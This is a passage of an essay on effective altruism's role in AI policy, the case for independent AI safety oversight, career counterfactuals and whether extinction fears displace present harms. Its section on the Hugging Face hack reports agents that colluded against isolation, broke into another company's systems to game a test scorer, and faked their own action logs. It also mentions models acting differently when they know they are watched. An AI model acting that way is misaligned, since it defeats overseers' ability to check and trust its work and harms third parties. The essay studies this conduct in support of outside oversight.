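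Organizations that share a funder don't always reach the same conclusions. The Review says that the Forecasting Research Institute gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, yet the institute's median expert doesn't expect AGI until 2050. That forecast does little to help a donor who wants urgent action. Still, the Review has a point about disclosure. Anyone who relies on the METR and Redwood investigation should be able to see easily who funds its authors and where they used to work.

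### Does the movement hurt the industry or help it?

Sacks has accused effective altruists both of crippling American AI and of serving the companies that build it, which is the criticism made by Gebru and the other critics discussed earlier. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) summarises an August 2026 podcast in which he argued that proposed AI rules would help established companies capture their regulators, while stifling innovation and possibly handing the lead to China.

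Both charges can be true, but of different companies. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that many in the movement think "fewer players who are more carefully watched" are safer, so they are not eager to reduce concentration in the industry. A rule written on that basis could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Export controls on advanced chips cost Nvidia sales in China but slow the Chinese rivals of American AI companies. An agreed slowdown would slow the leading companies' growth and hurt their chip suppliers, but it would also save the leading companies some of the expense of racing each other.

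The charge therefore means little unless the critic names a specific company and rule. Many critics also have a stake in the debate. In early 2024, when VentureBeat looked for outside views of the movement's influence, two of the sceptics it found were founders of Cohere and AI21 Labs, which compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2025 the AI industry also had its own $100 million political operation, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

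### Congressional staff on a donor's payroll

The most concrete evidence of the movement's influence in Washington came out in October 2023, well before Sacks's campaign, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had one of these fellows. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing system for AI. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress and federal agencies.

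Many of these fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and another Moskovitz foundation gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One of the Republican hosts, Senator Jim Banks, later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

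Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called Horizon's fellowship programme a conflict of interest, saying the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen fellows for their views and leaves their work to the offices that host them. Some of its fellows have published essays against apocalyptic predictions about AI.

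The money came largely from Moskovitz's foundations, and a rule like Banks's would restrict sales by the industry's biggest chipmaker, so Stretton's description is not quite right. Horizon's reply is also incomplete, because a donor can influence a senator without telling an aide what to think. Paying for an AI specialist instead of a housing specialist changes what the office has time to work on. Congress could reduce this influence by hiring more technical staff itself, which would also give its members less reason to accept donor-funded aides.

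More worryingly, Bordelon's later article reports that several biosecurity and AI researchers would criticise the movement only anonymously, because its donors funded their organisations or might do so in future. One said that constant repetition had led Washington to skip research on the question "Is there risk?" Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, claimed that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present problems as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale threats began long before its first grant in 2016.

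Berger defended his foundation by recalling that people had called its pandemic work speculative until COVID arrived. That is a good answer to the charge that the risks are imaginary, but it doesn't address the charge that one funder dominates the debate. Hanson said that plenty of people in technology disagreed with effective altruists but had no "funding or organizations to make a counter-position". His complaint was fair in 2023, but the industry's political spending has since made it much weaker.

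Officials may also be harder to influence than either side assumes. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Department of Defense, told VentureBeat that people there were working on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into" Washington. In November 2023, a director at the Future of Life Institute urged Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open AI models, but Lieu wouldn't commit. According to the Stanford Review, he introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the hack. The hack seems to have influenced him more than the lobbying did.

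### The objection from democratic theory

The more careful version of the complaint began inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticised the study of existential risk while working at two of its main centres, in Oxford and Cambridge. Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge centre, and Open Philanthropy had given the Oxford one over $14 million.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field depends on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines longtermism, transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanists want technology to improve on human nature, and total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible, including by creating more people. Few people hold even one of these three views. Cremer and Kemp also use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power whose members would be unlikely to be picked at random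 from the population. Effective altruists who advise governments on AI seem to fit this definition.

People with different values would choose different risks. A techno-utopian considers a future without advanced technology a catastrophe, and so would look for a safe way to build advanced AI. Someone content with existing technology might prefer not to build it at all. Cremer and Kemp noticed that existential risk researchers were willing to ban dangerous experiments in biology but rarely proposed stopping AI, and they knew of no convincing reason for the difference. They also warned that governments often use emergencies to take powers they later keep, and that the threat of human extinction would sound like the most serious emergency.

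Some of this criticism is out of date, since people close to the movement now campaign openly for a slowdown. But a change in the movement's policy doesn't give the public more say in that policy. In the 2024 version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp added that the approach serves the interests of elites who are contributing to existential risk.

Cremer described how the paper was written in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors, partly in disputes over whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. She doesn't mention any funder threatening to do so, but researchers who depend on a few donors may censor themselves without a threat.

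The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings makes a broader argument about the power of large donors in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022). She argues that philanthropy can put people under the power of others even when it benefits them. If a donor makes choices that citizens should make together, she finds that objectionable even when the results are good. Her argument directly challenges effective altruists, who tend to judge a gift by its results.

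Rob Reich, in *Just Giving* (2018), is also wary of foundations, because they are powerful, answer to almost nobody and enjoy tax breaks at the public's expense. But he thinks they can be useful in a democracy. A foundation can spend decades on a risky idea because it doesn't need profits, as companies do, or face elections, as politicians do. If the idea works, the public can decide whether to adopt it.

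Open Philanthropy's early AI grants fit Reich's defence well. It funded research on AI risk when almost no government cared about the subject, and a vote on its 2015 budget would probably have sent the money elsewhere. Some effective altruists therefore reply to Cremer and Kemp that democratic grant-making would never find neglected causes. Reich's defence fits the fellowships much less well, because it depends on foundations testing ideas and the public's representatives choosing among them. A foundation that also pays the representatives' advisers influences both the testing and the choice.

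### Does the public share the worry?

In the best-documented recent poll, Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the breakdown. Asked about the risk of AI destroying humanity, 17% said this was almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which add up to the 63% in most headlines. The parties differed only a little, with about 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. Asked what to do, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know.

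Other polls have found similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% held that view. Singer cites an Ipsos survey from March in which 66% wanted AI development to slow down. Far fewer people support a pause, so the wording matters. In CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, most people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

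These answers show that people agree with a worry when a pollster mentions it, but not how much it matters to them compared with prices or healthcare, or what they would give up to deal with it. Some answers are also hard to take literally. If 17% of adults believed that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, they would presumably talk about it far more than they do. "Moderate risk" could mean one chance in a hundred to one person and one in three to another. In *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, a writer for Talking Points Memo warned against treating majority opinion as a guide to whether AI will kill us.

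The polls weaken Sacks's claim that donors manufactured the public's distrust. Quinnipiac found Americans much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans, and CBS found concern about jobs. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites another Associated Press poll, in which about 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres. Effective altruists have spent very little opposing data centres.

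The fear of extinction is different because the movement has spent many years and a great deal of money spreading it. Public First also began its poll the day after Amodei published his essay, when Coxon's warning was being widely reported. If people linked to the movement helped arrange that coverage, the 63% partly reflects their influence, so they can't cite it as independent proof that the public already agreed with them. Some respondents were skeptical of the warnings, though. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the same poll, says that about half thought AI executives sincerely believed their own warnings and 26% called the warnings marketing.

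### A poll isn't permission

Even overwhelming public support wouldn't answer Saunders-Hastings's objection. If a billionaire pays for a bridge that most of a town wants, the billionaire has still decided where to put it. Similarly, the 64% of Americans who think AI is moving too fast may have no view on licences, chip exports or restrictions on open models. Someone has to turn that unease into a particular law, and paid fellows and well-funded think tanks matter most at that stage.

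The movement's leaders tend to treat the criticism as a misunderstanding. Robinson told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that effective altruists could explain their approach better. A better explanation may help with readers of the White House memo, but not with Cremer and Kemp, who understood the ideas very well and objected anyway. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, said it was good that the movement has no leader. But this also means that nobody can vote the movement out or call it before a committee, even though it influences national policy, although a committee could call the chief executive of Coefficient Giving.

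Cremer and Kemp want ordinary people to deliberate on which risks to take, not just answer surveys. Funders could try this while still searching for neglected causes and choosing research projects themselves. They could pay for randomly selected citizens to spend several weekends questioning experts on AI policy, and let the movement's critics choose half of the experts. The exercise would achieve little unless the funders promised in advance to publish the citizens' verdict and explain any decision to ignore it.

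The complaint about process applies at least as strongly to AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders said in September that a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all the decisions about AI, with "virtually no input" from the public. Moskovitz can pay for a senator's adviser, but the head of an AI company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people without asking anyone. If the administration succeeded in driving effective altruists out of Washington and passed no rules of its own, it would give those company heads more power without giving the public any more.

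## The case for conscientious people outside the industry to work on AI safety and regulation

There is a case for working on AI safety and regulation at universities, nonprofits and public bodies, even for people who distrust both AI companies and the wealthy movement that helped start two of them, and who may want nothing to do with either. The case starts with how companies decide what to spend on safety.

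### Companies don't pay for most of the harm

A company has a financial reason to take a precaution if it costs less than the losses it is expected to save the company. The public would count everyone's losses. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and lowers the chance of an accident by *p*. The accident would cost the company *L*, and would cost everyone together *H*. The company gains from the precaution only if

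*p* × *L* > *C*

but the public as a whole gains if

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, and the AI company responsible could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt. A $10 million test that cuts the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points prevents $100 million of expected damage, so it is worth paying for from the public's point of view. But it saves the company only $5 million in expected losses, so a company that looked only at its own finances would skip it. Economists call costs that fall on others externalities, and governments regulate polluting factories for the same reason.

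The Hugging Face hack is an example of this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that it was responsible. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Better monitoring would have helped both companies, since the agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had no say in how much OpenAI spent on it.

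Lawsuits can shift some of the cost back to the company. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged the hack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety. Companies that expect to lose such cases have more reason to be careful. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, no company can pay more than it has, and the evidence is mostly in the company's own records.

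### Companies know more than their regulators

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

A regulator who doesn't know how often AI agents escape from test environments can't judge how strict a rule on containing them should be. She can ask the companies, but without technical staff she may not know what to ask for. The companies also have an interest in the cheapest rule that sounds adequate, and they can mislead her without lying because they choose which tests to run and which results to send.

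### Staff lose money when caution wins

AI companies pay many of their employees partly in shares. An engineer who owns $5 million in shares loses $500,000 if reporting a problem delays a product and cuts the company's value by 10%. Anthropic says that evaluators need to be independent, which includes not owning shares in the company they evaluate. But many of the people inside AI companies who decide whether a model is safe enough to release are shareholders.

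One Anthropic employee argued in a public discussion that owning company shares hardly affected their judgement, and that their friends and their secure, prestigious job probably biased them much more. That may well be true, and it strengthens the case for outside checks, because an outsider can avoid both owning shares and depending on the company for friends and status. But AI safety is a small field, and an evaluator who used to work with the people she evaluates still has social ties to them, even if she owns no shares.

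### Somebody will write the rules anyway

AI regulators need people who can tell a good test from a bad one. If all the experts who distrust the industry stay away, officials will get that knowledge from the industry. This already happens in Europe, where committees draft the technical standards that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the main committee.

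In the United States the companies have even more freedom. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and their infrastructure partners are writing the rules themselves, while President Trump praises their "tremendous self-policing". Critics told CNBC that this was like letting drug companies sell medicines without a regulator's approval.

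A critic who joins a standards committee might lose every vote and still be listed among the experts it consulted, which would make weak rules look respectable. She can limit the damage by publishing her objections, or by resigning if nobody takes them seriously. Refusing to take part works as a protest only if the process can't go on without her, and six large technology companies have already signed a voluntary White House accord on how to regulate themselves.

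This case holds even if AI poses no risk of extinction. A person refused a job because of a faulty AI system suffers a harm that the system's maker mostly doesn't. He can't see how the maker tested the system, and the maker's staff would lose money if fixing the fault delayed a sale. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy therefore has the same reasons to want independent experts at the regulator. Her doubts would affect which harms she wanted those experts to work on first, and perhaps how many experts she thought the public should pay for.

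### What outsiders do

University researchers can study questions that no company would pay to answer, and publish results that would embarrass a company. Evaluators at nonprofits such as METR test models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Others investigate incidents, sit on standards committees, draft bills or bring cases like California's. Governments also hire technical staff to do some of this work.

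The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is one of the best-known public bodies of this kind. Its researchers test leading models, often before release, and helped produce the study mentioned earlier that found AI more persuasive than champion debaters. The institute has published a report on AI agents that behaved in unsanctioned ways during its cybersecurity tests. It has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, so it needs their cooperation.

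Other outsiders summarise existing research. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers what AI can do, the risks and possible safeguards, but does not make policy recommendations. A minister in a country with no AI institute can read it before meeting a company's lobbyists.

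### The investigation of the Hugging Face hack

The fullest recent example of outside work on an incident is the August 2026 investigation that METR and Redwood Research conducted at OpenAI's request. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had agreed on two days, but when they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data.

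OpenAI gave the researchers over 70,000 messages and files exchanged between its agents, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood, that they took no payment. They did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

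METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Jerusalem Post noted that nobody had reported the 700 figure before. OpenAI published its own report the same day without giving a number, but said METR's was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

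The researchers also found that the agents, which were taking a cybersecurity test, attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Most news reports said they had attacked it to steal the answers, but they had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems. They were trying to get past a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

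Some agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The researchers found faked entries in at least 96 records, about 7%. These were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers couldn't rule out having missed more sophisticated fakes.

Given these findings, regulators should ask for more than closer monitoring of each agent, which might be enough if only one had gone wrong. When hundreds cooperate, each agent's record may show only a small part of the plan, so someone also has to examine how the agents communicate. If agents can alter their records, an inspector needs a copy that the agents can't reach.

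### What the investigators couldn't check

OpenAI agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, but these didn't cover whether the hack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were. OpenAI has said that agents began using unsanctioned message boards in May and that they went on compromising its own systems after July 13. The researchers couldn't investigate either of these. The UK institute's report on its own tests provides a little of the missing evidence, and METR cites it as a sign that other companies' agents have set up similar message boards.

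The researchers also had no access to the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. Three people couldn't read all the records in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The researchers didn't notice the agents doing the analysis lying, but weren't confident they would have.

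OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. But in a footnote, the researchers acknowledged that METR needs good relations with companies and that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They admitted that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

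Readers disagreed about how much this mattered. A version of the report was posted on the online forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One commenter there objected that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Another considered the report limited but much better than one from OpenAI alone.

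The second reader is right about what the report achieved, since without it the public might still not know how many agents took part. The first is right that it should be replaced by something closer to an air crash investigation, where the airline doesn't choose which days of the flight's history to examine and investigators don't need its invitation to investigate the next crash.

### Access that a company can take back

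Outside evaluators' access has improved since August, though companies still decide how much to give. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. In September, as public alarm about the hack grew, Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators within Anthropic and give them access similar to employees'. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

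Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving six METR researchers employee-level access. They have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't block their conclusions, but it can remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are promising, but nobody outside the arrangement can yet tell how well they work when METR finds something that would delay a product.

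OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the staff's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

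Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help outsiders find their "blind spots". OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but said it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

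Apollo did win the important right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. Its researchers can't publish something they learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can say so, and readers will at least know where the gaps are.

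Employees may still be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and there is no independent account of what happened. But evaluations would get worse if employees believed, even mistakenly, that talking to evaluators could get them fired.

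Outsiders also depend on companies for computing power. OpenAI gave the three researchers an amount of free access to its models that few university groups could have paid for, and raised its usual rate limits so that they could finish. A public body with its own computing budget and a legal right to the records could do such an investigation without having to ask a company for either.

### When safety research mainly helps the product

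An outsider can also do excellent work that leaves the public no safer, and it can be hard to tell when this has happened. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many language models' general ability with their scores on tests that researchers treat as measures of safety. The more able models also did better on many of these tests, including a popular one for truthfulness. A company can therefore make a model more capable in the ordinary way and present the higher score as progress on safety. Scores on other tests, including some for social bias, had little or no link to general ability.

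In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research has since shown that scores can also mislead because models behave differently when they are aware that someone is testing or overseeing them. So a model could get a better safety score by becoming better at recognising tests. Outsiders who find such flaws do valuable work, because a company gains little from learning that its good results mean less than it thought.

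Goodfire's work at OpenAI is harder to classify. Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models, and its assessment will cover debugging and safety during training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. The findings might make OpenAI's models safer and save the company a great deal of money. That's no reason to avoid the work, but OpenAI would probably pay for much of it anyway, so donors and public-spirited researchers can do more good elsewhere.

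### Joining a company instead

Many people who worry about AI have concluded that they can do more inside an AI company. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led research on how dangerous advanced AI might be. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude.

He thought the job suited his skills and would teach him how AI companies really work. He also thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, for much the same reasons as its early backers. He argued that one person's work there might still be worthwhile even if the company did more harm than good.

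Carlsmith acknowledged the other side of the argument. He put the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and believed no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thought no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He could imagine a time when Anthropic ought to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would.

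Others have objected that safety-minded employees lend a company their skills and good name, and gradually come to agree with their colleagues. Carlsmith acknowledged these dangers. He also admitted that Anthropic already employs a worrying share of the people who work on AI safety, and that he was adding to the problem. One critic asked why someone in his position would accept shares. Carlsmith replied that he took the conflict of interest seriously but had decided to accept them for now, partly to donate more and partly for his own and his family's security.

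80,000 Hours takes a middle position, advising people to judge each job separately because some roles at leading AI companies could do a lot of good and others could do serious harm, especially those that mainly make AI more powerful. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, since a candidate has to predict what a team will do before joining it, and the team's work may change afterwards.

Carlsmith's doubts are a good argument for having capable people outside AI companies. If a well-informed employee isn't sure that his company would stop when it should, the public can't rely on its employees to stop it. Outsiders still need help from employees, though. The METR and Redwood researchers couldn't have understood their data without the nine OpenAI staff who answered their questions.

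### Two job offers

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a careful engineer has two job offers. One is a safety job at an AI company, where her work would do 100 units of good a year. The other is a technical post at a regulator, where she would have less access and fewer resources, and her work would do 40 units.

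If she turns down the company, it will certainly hire the runner-up, who would do 90% as much good. If she turns down the regulator, which pays less, there is a one in four chance that it will find someone else who would do 90% as much good. Otherwise the post will stay empty for the year.

Let *V* be the good she would do in a job, *f* the chance that someone else would fill it, and *q* the share of that good the other person would do. Her counterfactual impact is

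*V* × (1 − *f* × *q*)

She adds 100 × (1 − 0.9), or 10 units of good, at the company and 40 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.9), or 31 units, at the regulator. She therefore does about three times as much good at the regulator, although the job itself does less than half as much.

These numbers are invented, and changing them can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Company | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 31 |
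| The company's runner-up would do only half as much good as she would | 50 | 31 |
| The runner-up she displaces takes another safety job, worth 20 units, that would have stayed empty | 30 | 31 |
| The regulator has so little power that her work there would do only 10 units of good | 10 | 8 |

The calculation depends most on the runner-up, who would take the job if she didn't. People who join companies often assume the runner-up would be careless. That may be true for a senior manager who can delay a release, but it's less likely on a safety team that chooses among many worried applicants. The calculation also leaves out any harm she would do by helping the company release a dangerous product sooner. If she caused 5 units more harm a year than the runner-up would, that would halve her impact at the company in the first case.

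She can find out some of this before she decides. The regulator can tell her how long the post has been empty and how many qualified people applied. She can ask the company for an example of a release that its safety team delayed, and then ask a former employee whether it happened that way.

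## Whether attention to extreme risks displaces other concerns

An engineer who spends a year on AI safety can't spend the same year on biased hiring software or malaria. Many critics think that, across society, the attention, money and political effort going to extreme AI risks similarly leave less for the harms AI already does or for the world's poorest people. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial, to which it replies, urged readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

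### What counts as displacement

The claim compares the real world with one that nobody can observe. Suppose that extreme risks receive an extra amount *X*. Present harms then receive *P*, but would otherwise have received *P*₀. The share displaced is

(*P*₀ − *P*) ÷ *X*

If AI safety gains $100 million and work on discrimination loses $20 million that it would otherwise have had, each dollar gained displaces 20 cents. Displacement is zero if all the money for AI safety is new, and negative if worry about one danger makes people give more to work on others. A falling share of funding doesn't by itself show displacement, because work on present harms could drop from half of all AI philanthropy to a tenth and still have more money than before if the total grew more than fivefold.

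Each version of the claim needs its own evidence. Researchers can test the effect on public concern by warning people about extinction and measuring whether they then worry less about bias. The best evidence of displaced funding would be a foundation cutting its grants on present harms to pay for AI safety. In politics, it would be lawmakers dropping a bill or a regulator moving inspectors to other work. For global poverty, it would be grants or careers that would otherwise have gone to helping poor people.

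### Experiments on readers

Jecker and colleagues describe how displacement might work in a reader's mind. Next to human annihilation, they argue, misinformation and privacy violations look trifling.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first study recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was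 of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could be chance. If people had a fixed amount of worry, these ratings should have fallen. Participants in the third study also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

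One result does fit Jecker and colleagues' account. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 27 hypotheses for that study, so a few striking results could appear by chance, and after they corrected for this, the effect just missed the usual threshold for significance (*P* = 0.051). The third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reported *P* value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which all but rules out a fall as large as 0.42. The earlier drop may have come from chance or from a difference in design, since participants in the second study rated one statement about each kind of outcome and those in the third rated all the statements.

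The article's title overstates its evidence. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems. Her participants read five headlines once, which is a weak substitute for years of news. They could also rate every concern highly, whereas a senator with time for one hearing or a donor with a fixed budget has to choose. The first two studies asked for a ranking as well, but the article's test of displacement relies on the ratings.

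AI campaigners have a reason to doubt that fear of extinction crowds out other fears. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and they found that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a practical reason to talk about present harms.

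### News coverage and politics

Few news articles about AI's harms mention existential risks. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to label the harms in the 16,312 that reported any. About half the articles covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third covered legal and rights problems, such as discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%. The labels were imperfect, and paywalls kept many articles out of the sample, but these problems would have to be very large to account for the sevenfold gap between societal harms and existential risks.

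Because those figures pool nearly three years of coverage, they can't show whether stories about extinction pushed others out. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of AI articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and vague references to "AI risks" became more common. Worries about extinction and about other harms could both have grown in that time. News reports also put more emphasis on tangible harms to society than the academic literature on AI risk does, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025).

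Google searches followed a similar pattern. After the burst of extinction warnings in spring 2023, people searched more for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright. But interest in AI as a whole was growing, which could hide some displacement. In a simple statistical model that allows for this growth, a surge in searches about existential risk is associated with moderately fewer searches for copyright and slightly fewer for AI ethics, but more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other links are too weak to distinguish from zero. The results would also be misleading if some other event drove both kinds of search.

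In Washington, attention to extreme risks does not seem to have displaced other concerns about AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights, though introducing a bill takes little effort. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its provisions on bias as well as those on dangerous models.

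British policy gives the critics more support. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned extreme dangers or closely related subjects, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers. In February 2025 the government announced that its AI Security Institute would not focus on bias, so a public body with limited staff put the gravest dangers ahead of discrimination. But by then ministers were also stressing national security and economic growth, so fear of extinction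 may have had little to do with the decision.

In Brussels, the main threat to rules on present harms has been deregulation. The European AI & Society Fund pays civil society groups to work on AI and people's rights. In 2025 it commissioned a legal analysis to help these groups defend those rights while the European Commission tried to "simplify" its technology laws, according to the Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*.

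### Who pays for work on present harms

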